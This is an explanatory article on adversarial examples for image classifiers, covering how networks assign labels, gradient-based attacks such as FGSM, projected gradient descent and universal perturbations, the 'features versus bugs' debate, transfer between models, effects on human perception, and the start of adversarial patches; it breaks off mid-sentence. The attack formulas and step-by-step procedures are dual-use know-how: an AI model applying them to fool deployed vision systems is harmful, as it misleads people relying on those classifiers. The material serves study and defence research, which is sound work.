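# Adversarial patches and texture changes that make image classifiers mislabel objects

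## How an image classifier assigns a label, and four ways it can be misled

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of multiplications and additions. Training sets the constants in those chains, called parameters. During training, a computer goes through a large set of labeled photographs and adjusts the parameters until the classifier's outputs match the labels as often as possible.

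Networks of this kind do well on ordinary photographs but make mistakes that no person would make. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an elephant photograph that a network labels correctly at first but confidently labels a clock after a faint change to the pixels. The altered photograph is an adversarial example, an input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. Communications of the ACM's *When Images Fool AI Models* reports that altered images can also mislead the models behind chatbots. A network can also mislabel a strange picture when there is no attack, and telling the cases apart requires some knowledge of how it assigns a label.

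### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of numbers. A common input size is 224 × 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue, each from 0 to 255), or 150,528 numbers in total. The documentation for Keras, a software library for neural networks, includes an example in which ResNet-50, a standard network with 25.6 million parameters, classifies an elephant photograph of this size. The network assigned 82.7% to "Indian elephant", 11.2% to "tusker" and 6.1% to "African elephant". The other 997 labels shared about 0.01%.

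The list comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs on which researchers train and compare classifiers. Its most used version has about 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes, according to *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025). Some classes are very narrow. *Can a deep net see a cat* (Piekniewski, 2016) points out that there is no "cat" class, only tabby, tiger cat, Persian, Siamese and Egyptian cat. Dogs take up 120 classes. Researchers who want to know whether a network recognises "an elephant" therefore have to combine classes. In the Keras example, Indian and African elephant together get 88.8%, and whether to include "tusker" is a matter of judgement.

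The network does not produce percentages directly. Its last layer gives each class a score (or logit), which can be any number, positive or negative. A formula called softmax then turns the scores s into probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s₁₀₀₀))

The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores. In the Keras example, "Indian elephant" is about 7.4 times as probable as "tusker" because its score is 2.0 higher. The probabilities always add up to 1 across the fixed list, so a picture of something that is not on the list still gets a label. For the same reason, the elephant's probability can fall sharply while its score stays the same, if another score rises enough.

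### Filters, receptive fields and attention

ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, so its first layer holds a set of small filters. Networks in the ResNet family have 64 of them, each covering 7 × 7 pixels in three colours (Farhadi and Pratt 2026, *Lecture 8*, University of Washington course slides). The network slides each filter across the picture. At every position it multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixels underneath and adds up the results, so a filter for a slanting edge, for example, gives a large output wherever such an edge occurs. Each later layer does the same to the outputs of the layer before it, and occasional pooling steps shrink the grid of outputs.

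The receptive field of a unit is the part of the image that can influence it. For a unit in the first layer, it is 7 × 7 pixels. Units in later layers combine the outputs of several neighbouring units in the layer below, so their receptive fields are larger, and late in the network they can cover most of the image.

How much of that reach does the task require? Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, report figures for BagNets, which are versions of ResNet-50 with a cap on the receptive field. With a cap of 9 × 9 pixels, the right label is still among the network's top five for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures. With 33 × 33 pixels the figure is 86.4%, against 92.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50. So local scraps of surface, with no information about how they fit together, are enough to sort most of ImageNet. (This doesn't prove that an ordinary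 ResNet-50 sorts it that way.)

Many convolutional networks compute class scores from averaged features. The last grid of features has K numbers at each position. The network averages each of the K numbers over all positions, multiplies each average by a weight for the class, and adds the results. Because these steps are linear, calculating each position's contribution to the "elephant" score first and then averaging the contributions gives the same result. A small area with a very large contribution to another class can therefore outweigh an elephant that fills the rest of the frame.

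Vision transformers, the main alternative design, first cut the picture into square tiles. (The literature calls the tiles "patches", but they are unrelated to adversarial patches.) A 224 × 224 photograph becomes 196 tiles of 16 × 16 pixels. An operation called self-attention then recomputes each tile's description as a weighted mixture of all the tiles, with weights that depend on their contents, so any part of the picture can influence any other from the first layer on. Veerabadran and colleagues trained convolutional and self-attention models on the same data, reached nearly equal ImageNet accuracy (86.3% and 86.6%), and made adversarial images with both.

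### Which pixels to change

Both designs are differentiable, so a computer can calculate how fast a class score would rise if any one pixel value rose slightly. The rates for all 150,528 pixel values together form the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels, or input gradient.

Training uses the same calculation but keeps the picture fixed. The computer works out how each parameter affects the score of the correct class, then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise that score. The blog post *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* describes the attack as the reverse of this process. Using the same code, the attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the pixels slightly to raise the score of any class they choose.

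The input gradient can also be used to find which pixels matter to a label. Farhadi and Pratt do this by taking its absolute value and drawing the result as a map. A cruder method is to cover part of the photograph and classify it again. On their elephant picture, the probability of "elephant" varies between 0.95 and 0.75 depending on the masking. The gradient covers every pixel in one backward pass through the network, but it is accurate only for very small changes to the pixels.

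A toy example in the same blog post shows why small changes can have a large effect. The classifier has ten inputs, 2, −1, 3, −2, 2, 2, 1, −4, 5 and 1, each with a weight of +1 or −1. The score is the weighted sum, −3, which corresponds to a 5% probability for the class. Because the classifier is linear, the gradient is the list of weights. Raising every input with a positive weight by 0.5 and lowering every input with a negative weight by 0.5 adds 0.5 to the score for each input, or 5 in total. The score rises from −3 to 2, and the probability rises to 88%.

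With 150,528 inputs instead of ten, and the same weights of +1 and −1, a step of about 0.00003 per input would add the same 5 points. That number is only an illustration, because real networks are nonlinear and their gradients are uneven. But they are built from mostly linear parts, such as filters and weighted sums, and an attacker can handle the nonlinearity by taking a small step, recomputing the gradient and repeating.

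### What the attacker may change, knows and wants

A claim that an attack works, or that a defence stops it, means little without a threat model, a description of what the attacker knows, wants and is allowed to change.

Attacks that use faint noise are usually not allowed to change any number in the image by more than a fixed amount ε, which is called an L∞ limit. Veerabadran and colleagues set ε between 2 and 16 on the 0–255 scale in their main experiments. Other threat models let the attacker change a small region in any way. It also matters whether the attacker can give the classifier a file directly or has to go through a camera. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) says that all earlier work had assumed the attacker could supply a file. It reports that a large fraction of adversarial images still got a wrong label after being photographed with a phone. But a slight change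 to the image can undo the effect. OpenAI published a cat picture with noise that made a network label it "desktop computer", and enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002 restored the label "tabby cat".

A white-box attacker has full access to the model's parameters and can compute the gradient directly. A black-box attacker sees only the outputs. If these include scores, the attacker can still estimate the gradient by changing the input values slightly, one at a time, which takes 150,528 queries per step if done naively. If the model returns only a label, the estimate fails because a tiny change usually leaves the label the same. OpenAI uses a thought experiment to argue that withholding scores is not a defence, because the model still mislabels the same images and the attacker has only lost information that helps find them. The attacker can instead build the adversarial example on a different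 network and hope that it also fools the target model.

Noise made to mislead one network often misleads others too. Veerabadran and colleagues made noise with ε = 2 using one set of networks, then tested it on a network outside that set. Given two classes, that network chose the one the noise favored in 85.3% of trials. People given a comparable choice did so in 52% of trials, against 50% for guessing. The effect on people is real but tiny, and Google DeepMind (2024), in its summary of the work, stresses that people still see the original object clearly.

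An untargeted attack lowers the probability of the correct class and succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack raises the probability of one chosen wrong class. An untargeted attack can therefore succeed with a minor error, such as labeling an elephant a "tusker", which is much less alarming than labeling it a clock. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) studied adversarial examples that carry over from one model to another. For one standard attack method, 59.5% were given a label that the second model already ranked in its top three. Of those made from pictures of dogs and their relatives, 85.7% were given the label of another animal in the same group.

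### An elephant, a cat and four kinds of mistake

An attacker can make ResNet-50 label a photograph of an elephant "tabby cat", even if it labels the original correctly. One way is to add faint noise by computing the gradient of the "tabby cat" score and shifting all 150,528 numbers in the image slightly, none by more than ε. Another is to add an adversarial patch, which fills one small region with whatever pixels work best. A patch of 50 × 50 pixels would cover 5% of the picture. Tom Brown, a Google researcher who worked on patches, told Scientific American in *How to Hack an Intelligent Machine* that traditional attacks change every pixel by a small amount, whereas "we change a few pixels by a large amount." A person notices the patch immediately but still recognizes the elephant.

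Noise and patches are both attacks in the full sense, because someone searches for a change that makes the classifier give the wrong label to an image that has a correct one.

Swapping textures is different on both counts. Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer, which repaints one image with the visual statistics of another, to make pictures with the shape of one class and the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. The change is easy to see and covers a large area, and nobody tuned the pictures until a classifier failed. It isn't obvious which labels would count as failures either, and the instructions to the human participants included the sentence "There is no right or wrong answer". The pictures are diagnostic tests of whether shape or texture decides the label when the two conflict. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*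 (2026) cautions that such a test measures which cue dominates when they disagree, not how much everyday recognition depends on each. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) uses the pictures to check whether the parts of a network's internal representation that carry shape can be separated from those that carry texture.

In the best-known published example, ResNet-50 labels a cat shape with elephant texture "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence. There seems to be no documented case of a classifier labelling an elephant a cat, whether because of texture, noise or a patch. The closest recorded case is the elephant labelled a clock. Geirhos and colleagues' test set contained five images for each of the 16 × 16 pairings of shape and texture, including elephant shapes with cat texture, but the paper gives no separate result for that pairing. No technical obstacle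 explains the gap, since an attacker can compute the gradient for any of the 1,000 classes from any starting picture.

### The leopard-print sofa

The remaining kind of mistake involves no alteration. In *Suddenly, a leopard print sofa appears…*, Khurshudov (2015) gave a convolutional network called CaffeNet an ordinary photograph of a sofa with a leopard-print cover. The network returned class 290, which is the jaguar on the ImageNet list.

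Khurshudov guesses that the network mislabels the spotted sofa because of its training data. Leopards, jaguars and cheetahs have differently patterned spots, and small local filters can detect spots in any pose and from any angle, whereas a leopard's outline changes every time it moves. Spotted sofas are rare. If a training set held 99 leopards and one such sofa, a rule that labeled every image "leopard" would be wrong only 1% of the time. In this explanation, the network learned a rule that works well for its training pictures, and the sofa is an exception.

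By the definition above, the sofa is not an adversarial example, because nobody altered the photograph to get a wrong label. Like the cat with elephant skin, it pairs one object's shape with another's texture, though its spots come from upholstery rather than style transfer. Still, everyone agrees that it is a sofa, so "jaguar" is a plain error. The next step of the same experiment comes closer to an adversarial example. Khurshudov rotated the picture by 90 degrees for Wolfram's ImageIdentify, an online recognition service, and admitted to having "cheated a bit". Because he deliberately altered the picture and this led to a wrong label, the rotation is a very simple attack under a threat model that permits it.

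People can also collect unaltered photographs that a classifier mislabels. Weights & Biases' *An Introduction to Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* describes one such set, ImageNet-A, which Hendrycks and colleagues named "natural adversarial examples". The network DenseNet-121 labels about 2% of them correctly. Despite the name, these are ordinary errors gathered in one place. The collectors kept photographs because a classifier had failed on them, so the 2% figure does not estimate how accurate a classifier is on photographs that were not selected this way.

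## Small changes spread across the whole image

Researchers have to gather naturally mislabelled photographs one at a time, but an attacker who alters photographs can start from almost any that a classifier labels correctly. The alteration, called a perturbation, can be too faint for a person to notice.

### A limit on every value

Let x be the list of numbers that makes up the original image, and x′ the altered list. In symbols, the L∞ limit is

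maxᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε

All the pixel values may change at once. Some papers give ε on a scale from 0 to 255, and others use a scale from 0 to 1, where the smallest step an ordinary image file can record is 1/255.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) justify this limit in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A file with 8 bits per colour value discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier should give the same label to two images that differ by less than that everywhere.

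The other common limit is on the L2 size of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Shifting all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 photograph by 1/255 has an L2 size of about 1.5. Switching two values from 0 to 1 has an L2 size of 1.4. An L2 limit therefore lets the attacker make large changes to a few values, which an L∞ limit forbids. Neither limit measures what a person sees. Brightening a whole picture by 8 levels and covering it with speckle of plus or minus 8 levels have the same L∞ size but look quite different.

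### From a slow search to a single step

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples of this kind in 2013 and gave them their name. They wanted the closest image x′ that a classifier gives a chosen label l. That problem is hard to solve directly, so they solved an easier one, which *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) states as

minimise c · ‖x − x′‖₂² + loss(x′, l), with every value of x′ between 0 and 1

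The first term is the squared L2 distance from the original, and the second is large when the classifier does not assign the label l. A larger c keeps the image closer to the original but puts less weight on getting the label l. The method runs L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation algorithm, with different values of c until it finds the one that gives the closest image that the classifier labels l.

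The search was necessary because random changes rarely work. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that Szegedy and colleagues found random sampling near an image inefficient for producing adversarial examples, which are sparse among the possible small changes. The optimiser found them reliably, with an average distortion as low as 0.062 according to *Adversarial Examples* (2018), but it was so slow that running it on every image in a large training set was nearly impossible.

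Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search with one step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here θ is the network's parameters, y is the correct label, and J is the loss, which training is meant to reduce. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry in the gradient ∇ₓJ, +1 or −1, and the attacker moves every value by the full ε in that direction. If the loss were exactly linear in the pixels, this would be the best possible attack under an L∞ limit, because a larger change to any value in that direction would always raise the loss more. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the chosen wrong label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

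In the paper's best-known picture, a step of ε = 0.007 changes the GoogLeNet network's output from "panda" to "gibbon". The paper's error rates come from smaller images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it used ε = 0.25, a quarter of the full brightness range. The change is easy to see, though people can still read the digits. A simple linear classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong. A maxout network, a type of multilayer neural network, got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, the data were scaled differently, and ε = 0.1 gave a convolutional maxout network an error rate of 87.15%.

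### Projected gradient descent

In a real network one long step can overshoot, so projected gradient descent, which Madry and colleagues introduced as an attack on image classifiers, takes many short ones:

1. Add a random number between −ε and +ε to every pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient of the cost at the current image.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
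4. Put any value that has moved more than ε from the original back to the edge of the allowed range. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from the second step.

Suppose a pixel value is 100, ε is 8 and α is 2, so the allowed range is 92 to 108. If the random start puts the value at 103 and the gradient then points upwards three times, the value goes to 105, 107 and 109, and the projection returns it to 108. Nakkiran (2019) used these values of ε and α, with ten steps, for L∞ attacks in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. Under an L2 limit, the projection shrinks the whole perturbation instead of clipping each value. The older basic iterative method also takes repeated small steps but starts from the unaltered image (*Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2020).

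To check the search, Madry and colleagues ran the attack from many random starting points near the same image and found that the runs ended at similar local maxima of the loss. They concluded, according to *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023), that no attack using only gradients should do much better. This inference from experiments does not cover attacks that use other information, and it assumes that the gradient is a useful guide, which some defences prevent. Even so, *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls the method the standard benchmark attack for testing defences. Defenders also use it to make training images, a practice called adversarial training.

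### One perturbation for most photographs

All of these methods compute a new perturbation for each photograph. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single perturbation v that would change the label of most photographs. They required that the size of v not exceed a limit ξ and that adding v change the label of at least a share 1 − δ of images.

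Their algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of photographs one by one. If adding the current v already changes a photograph's label, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise it finds the smallest extra change that gives the photograph another label, adds this change to v, and projects v back to the allowed size. It goes through the set repeatedly until v changes the labels of enough photographs.

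Perturbations built from 10,000 training photographs, with an L∞ limit of 10 on the 0–255 scale, changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 new ImageNet photographs, depending on the network. For ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, the figure was 84.0%. Even a perturbation built from only 500 photographs, fewer than one per ImageNet class, changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels. These rates are not quite error rates, because they include changes to labels that were already wrong.

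The attacker does not choose the new label. GoogLeNet mislabeled images from most classes as one of a few "dominant labels", which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues guess take up large regions of the space of possible images.

On CaffeNet, random noise with an L2 size of 2,000 (about 4% of the L2 size of an average photograph) changed 10% of labels, while a universal perturbation of the same size changed 85%. To explain the difference, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest adversarial perturbation for each of many photographs, which points straight at the nearest boundary between labels. Many of these directions lay close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image. If the directions were unrelated, no single perturbation could work much better than noise. A random perturbation drawn from the subspace's 100 main directions changed nearly 38% of labels on photographs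 that were not used to find the subspace.

So the network is vulnerable to changes in largely the same directions from one photograph to the next. This describes the geometry of the decision boundaries but does not explain why they lie so close to ordinary photographs.

### Near-linearity in many dimensions

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear. Earlier explanations had blamed extreme nonlinearity, which was thought to leave rare pockets of adversarial examples throughout the space of images. A worked example shows how linearity alone can be enough to produce them.

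Suppose a linear classifier chooses between "Indian elephant" and "tabby cat" for a 224 × 224 photograph with pixel values from 0 to 1. The elephant's lead is a weighted sum of the 150,528 inputs. Some weights are positive and some negative, and their average absolute value is 0.01. The elephant leads by 4, so the cat's probability is 1/(1 + e⁴), or about 2%.

The attacker now lowers every input with a positive weight by 1/255 and raises every input with a negative weight by 1/255. All the effects point the same way, so the lead falls by

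150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

The elephant's score is now 1.9 below the cat's, and the cat's probability is about 87%. If the attacker had chosen the direction of each change at random, most of the effects would have cancelled out. With weights of equal size, the typical shift would have been about 0.015.

The general argument has three premises:

1. In a linear model with n inputs and an average weight size of m, a change of ε per input can move the output by εmn.
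2. Images have so many inputs that εmn can be large even when ε is too small to notice.
3. Neural networks behave almost linearly around ordinary images, because their designers choose components that are easy to train, and linear components are easy to train.

If all three premises hold, imperceptible changes can flip the label. The first premise is simple algebra, and it explains why shallow linear classifiers are vulnerable too, which the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks cannot explain. As evidence for the third, Goodfellow and colleagues cite the success of their one-step attack, which should fail if the network's scores curve sharply within the distance ε. They also plotted a maxout network's scores for one digit as they moved it further along the attack direction. The scores followed long, nearly straight lines, and the wrong labels were stable over a wide range of ε, which is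 evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in small pockets.

They also tested RBF networks, which are strongly nonlinear and respond only to inputs close to a stored pattern. Under the same attack on MNIST, a shallow RBF network had an error rate of 55.4%, but its average confidence in its mistakes was only 1.2%. However, RBF networks generalise poorly to ordinary images.

The first premise may not hold, however. The product εmn grows with n only if m stays the same, and a network with twice as many inputs could have weights half as large. Whatever the value of m, when the weights are of equal magnitude, a change aligned with them moves the output √n times as far as a random change of the same size per pixel.

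*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenges the third premise. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning their response is made of flat pieces that meet at bends. If the linear explanation were right, a photograph and its adversarial version should lie on the same piece, but they did not. The response was also significantly more nonlinear in the direction of the fast gradient sign attack than in a random direction, and the paper concludes that the linear explanation's basic assumption is false. This seems too strong, since a score can cross many bends and still climb steadily. But the linear explanation does not predict unusual nonlinearity in the attack direction, so the result still counts against it.

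Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) add in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust, which they should be if near-linearity were the main cause.

The linear argument also doesn't explain why training produces weights that respond to patterns no person can see. It only shows what an attacker can do with 150,528 small weights once training has set them.

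### Non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues' answer is that those patterns are useful. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to each image:

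E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful non-robust feature is correlated with the correct label in ordinary images, but the attacker's change destroys or reverses that correlation. In Nakkiran's example, aeroplanes usually appear against blue sky, so a blue tint is evidence for "plane". An attack that makes a classifier label a dog as a plane may work partly by making the picture slightly bluer.

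The argument begins with the claim that ordinary image collections contain many such features. Training rewards anything that helps predict the label, so a faint pattern counts as much as an ear or a tail if it predicts equally well. The network therefore comes to depend on patterns that an attack can reverse with a small perturbation. On this account, the network has learned something true about the data, and the perturbation is evidence for the wrong label, though people don't see it.

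To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every picture seems to have the wrong label. They trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way, then used 100 steps of projected gradient descent to perturb each training image so that the network gave it a target label t. For CIFAR-10, they limited the perturbation to an L2 norm of 0.5, an average of about 2 levels out of 255 per color value. They stored each perturbed image with the label t, trained a new network from scratch on these pairs, and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

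In one version, they chose the target label t at random. In the other, they always used the next class on the list, so every bird was labeled "cat" and every cat "deer". They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as dog, bird and fish.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
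| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most striking, because a network that had learned from the visible content of those images would label real birds "cat" and real cats "deer", and would get almost everything wrong. Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. Only the perturbations connected the cat label with actual cats, so they must have contained patterns that real cats also have.

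In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to rebuild the CIFAR-10 training images so that they mainly contained the features that network used. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way classified 85.4% of unaltered test images correctly, and 48.2% when an attack could change each image by an L2 distance of up to 0.25. A network trained the same way on the original images classified 4.5% correctly under the same attack, so the difference must come from the training data.

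### Features, bugs or both

The journal Distill invited other researchers to comment and published six replies in August 2019. According to Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, the commenters reproduced many of the experiments and reported no failed replications. They disagreed about what the experiments meant.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that some of the accuracy came from ordinary, robust features. Suppose a feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can shift it by only 0.1. That is too little to reverse the feature. But if the labels are random, the feature starts out unrelated to them, and a shift of 0.1 towards each target label creates a faint correlation that a new network can learn. Goh trained a linear classifier on robust features alone. With random targets, it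 classified 23.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so part of the result in that version does come from robust features, and a more powerful classifier might have found more. With the next class as the label, it got only 6.8% right, worse than guessing, so robust features don't explain the result in the second version.

Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. He trained ten more networks of the same kind as the target network and changed the attack so that each step pushed the target towards the wrong label and the other ten towards the right one. The attack succeeded on 98.6% of images, compared with 99.6% for ordinary projected gradient descent. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with these images, the new network scored 2.5% on the real labels and matched the shifted labels 75.9% of the time. It had learned from the visible content because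 the perturbations contained no useful features.

He also built a case in which the data have no fragile patterns. The task is to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with some pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple rule would still work after L∞ changes of up to 0.9. But when a ResNet-18 was trained until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 was enough to change its answer on almost every test image. The same network was still robust after one pass through the training data, and became fragile because it later overfitted to the wrong labels.

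In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agree that such "bugs" exist and say they never meant to deny it. They claim that standard attacks exploit useful features, so removing the bugs would not remove the problem. This claim is weaker than the original paper's title suggests, but the relabelling experiment supports it.

Nakkiran also objects to the definition itself. For any robust feature, it is possible to construct a non-robust one with the same values on all ordinary data, so every dataset has non-robust features under the formal definition. Ilyas and colleagues concede the related point that adding a useless, fragile signal to a robust feature can produce something that meets their definition. They answer that a network trained on features of that kind would have failed the relabelling test, which makes the experiment stronger evidence than the definition.

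Researchers also disagree about how useful the features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that a useful feature should help with more than the task it came from, and concludes that networks cannot learn good general representations of images from non-robust features alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that the features may be small parts of things that people also recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless quirks of the dataset.

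Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to measure how often attacks use features or bugs. For each network they attacked, they trained four more with the same design but different random starting parameters. They then compared the average output of these four on the original image and on the perturbed one. A score of about 0 means the outputs barely differ, so the perturbation exploits a quirk of the attacked network and counts as a pure bug. A score of about 1 means they differ as much as the outputs for two ordinary images from the two classes, so the perturbation has changed features that all the networks use.

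For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, 39.6% of successful attacks scored below 0.10 at an L∞ limit of 3/255, compared with 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Very small perturbations therefore often exploit bugs, while slightly larger ones almost always change shared features. Attacks that exploit bugs are also easier to disrupt. When Crawford and colleagues applied small random crops, rotations, flips and colour changes to perturbed images, ordinary ones kept the wrong label 95.1% of the time, while images made to fool only one network returned to their original label 85.7% of the time.

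The two weaknesses also respond differently to training. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for parameters that still work well when changed slightly, reduced the share of bugs at 3/255 from 39.6% to 16.2%. But the average change needed to alter shared features remained 0.013, the same as after ordinary training, whereas adversarial training raised it to 0.051. This supports the 2019 reply that fixing bugs leaves the features in place.

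The main weakness of this work is that it identifies features by whether they affect other networks, which makes sense only if networks with different starting parameters learn much the same features. Crawford and colleagues state this as an assumption. They also tested only CIFAR-10 and a set of house-number photographs, and they say most real cases probably fall between a pure bug and a pure feature.

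### Why perturbations transfer between models

Szegedy and colleagues had already noticed that perturbations made for one network can also fool networks with a different design or different training images. This transfer can be used to test theories about why the perturbations work, because a random quirk of one network should not appear in another.

If the linear explanation is right and different models learn similar weights from similar data, adversarial examples should transfer between them. Goodfellow and colleagues tested adversarial digits made for a maxout network on two other models. When the maxout network and a linear classifier both misclassified a digit, they chose the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. When the maxout network and a more nonlinear RBF network were both wrong, they agreed 54.3% of the time. Both rates are far higher than unrelated mistakes would produce, and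 the linear classifier's closer agreement fits the explanation.

The feature explanation gives a simpler reason to expect transfer. If the fragile patterns are in the data, any network trained on the data can find them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on their relabelled images, with the next class as the label. The original perturbations more often fooled the designs that scored higher on unaltered photographs. Nakkiran's bugs are consistent with this. His ordinary L∞ attacks carried over to a newly trained network 52.1% of the time, while his modified attacks, from which a new network had learned nothing, did so only 0.8% of the time. In 2026, Crawford and colleagues confirmed that networks learn little from non-transferring perturbations: networks trained on them scored 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with the next class as the label, against 62.0% and 33.4% for ordinary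 perturbations.

The two explanations are compatible. Linearity lets many faint effects add up, and different networks add up the same effects because they share features.

Transfer is far from complete, though. A universal perturbation made for VGG-19 changed at least 53% of labels on each of five other networks, but one made for GoogLeNet changed only 39.2% on VGG-16. Attackers can improve transfer by computing the perturbation against several networks at once, so that it depends less on the quirks of any single one. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) used ten networks this way. Its targeted perturbations, with a fairly large ε of 32 or 40, fooled two networks outside the group between 57% and 89% of the time.

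### Effects on people

Elsayed and colleagues made those images to test whether the perturbations also transfer to people. In front of each network, they put a layer that blurred the outer parts of the picture, much as the eye does. Their 38 participants saw each image for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashing noise, and had to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

Any noise makes a picture harder to recognise, so the experiment included control images with the same perturbation turned upside down. Flipping it kept its strength and general look, but the flipped version changed the networks' classifications in fewer than 1.5% of cases. Participants made more mistakes with the real perturbation than with the upside-down one. The difference was clear for cats and dogs and for broccoli and cabbage, and borderline for spiders and snakes.

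In another condition, participants had to choose between two wrong answers, such as cat and dog for an aeroplane with a perturbation towards "dog". In all three groups of images, they chose the perturbation's target class more often than chance. Poorer picture quality cannot explain this, because it would not favour one wrong answer over the other. With unlimited time, people generally still recognised the original object.

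Veerabadran and colleagues, including all seven people who wrote the earlier paper, later pointed out that ε = 32 is large enough to hide important parts of a picture. With unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, people still made more errors with the real perturbation (13.5%) than with the upside-down one (8.9%), so hidden detail may have caused some of the original effect.

Their newer experiments avoided this problem. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like a given class. In one experiment with 389 people, both versions had adversarial perturbations of the same maximum size (ε), aimed at different wrong classes. For example, when those classes were elephant and clock, a person might have to say which of two nearly identical pictures of something else looked more like a clock. Averaged over ε from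 2 to 16, people chose the version that the networks favoured about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, and the effect grew with ε. The bias was larger for perturbations from networks that relied more on shape.

Earlier studies used stranger images and had conflicting results. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, people could often predict which label a machine would give to images such as television static or collages of object parts. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people and networks was weak and varied widely between images. It fell almost to chance when the experimenters controlled which images people saw and which answers they could choose from, and much of the agreement looked like educated guessing from colours and other superficial cues. Such guessing is less likely to explain Veerabadran and colleagues' result,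 because their two pictures were nearly identical.

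## Adversarial patches

Faint noise has to cover every pixel, which is easy when an attacker can edit the image file but hard when the attack has to work through a camera. An adversarial patch covers only one small region, so an attacker can print it as a sticker.

### Replacing pixels instead of nudging them

Let x be the original image, p the patch pattern on a canvas of the same size, and m a mask, which is a grid with 1 at every position inside the patch and 0 everywhere else. The attacked image is

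x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

with each value multiplied separately. Where m is 0, the original pixel stays. Where m is 1, the original disappears and the patch takes its place. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) contrasts this replacement with traditional attacks, which add noise to what is already there.

Under an L∞ limit of 8, an attacker can change a pixel value of 200 on the 0–255 scale to anything from 192 to 208. In a patch attack, the same value can become anything from 0 to 255 if it is inside the patch, but must stay at 200 if it is outside. The attack limits the number of ones in the mask, but not the size of the change.

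A 50 × 50 patch replaces 7,500 of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 photograph. If each of those values changes by half the full range, the change has an L2 norm of about 43, compared with 1.5 for shifting every value in the photograph by 1/255. Training a network to resist faint noise therefore does not prepare it for a change this large.

### One sticker for any scene

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, wanted a pattern that an attacker could make once and then use in scenes the attacker had never seen. They looked for the patch p that maximises

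E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

Here ŷ is the target class, and A is an operation that applies a transformation t (a rotation and a change of scale) to the patch and pastes it into photograph x at location l. The E stands for the average over random photographs, locations and transformations. In practice the training goes like this:

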